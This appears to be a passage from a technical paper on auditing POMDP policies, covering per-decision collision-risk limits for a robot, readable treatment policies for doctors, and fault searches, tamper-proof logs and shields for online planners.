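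The right limit depends on what the robot might hit. If a run has 35 decisions and the site accepts a 1% chance of a collision per run, each decision can carry a risk of only about 0.03%. In the velocity regulation task, full speed carries a risk of 2.8% even in a clear segment, so under that limit the robot could never go fast. A site where collisions only dent boxes could accept a much higher limit. The inspector can then search the traces for other faults, such as going slowly for no reason.

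Dobson and colleagues give medical treatment as an example of a POMDP, since a doctor has to infer a patient's condition from their history. The developer of a treatment policy probably has records of past treatment but no simulator that anyone fully trusts, and can't give patients risky treatments to fill gaps in the data. A mistake may be irreversible, and the reader is a doctor with little time.

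This suggests using a small tree or controller based on measurements doctors already understand, with rules such as "raise the dose after two high readings in a row". The developer can calculate its results under several plausible models of the disease and report the worst one. Doctors should also try to predict its recommendations for real cases before anyone relies on it.

The proof would be only as good as the models. The experiments in the earlier sections didn't involve patients, so the case for this choice rests more on reasoning than on direct evidence. If an opaque policy does much better under every plausible model, the hospital could show the doctor both that policy's advice and the readable policy's, and investigate cases where they differ.

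An online planner for a task with 10¹⁸ states or more has no complete policy to read, and its developers usually have a simulator. The audit is mainly a search for faults, and engineers will read the results. They should save the belief, the action, the random seed and the original search tree at every step, in a record that the agent can't change. XPOMCP can then check known requirements, using minimum thresholds that an expert sets in advance, and ILP can look for patterns that nobody expected. Planting faults in the planner would show how much the audit misses.

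None of this guarantees that the planner will avoid a rare disaster. If a few actions could cause one, the developer can compute a shield for them, in parts if the task divides naturally. If that isn't possible and testing can't show that the risk is low enough, the planner shouldn't have access to those actions.
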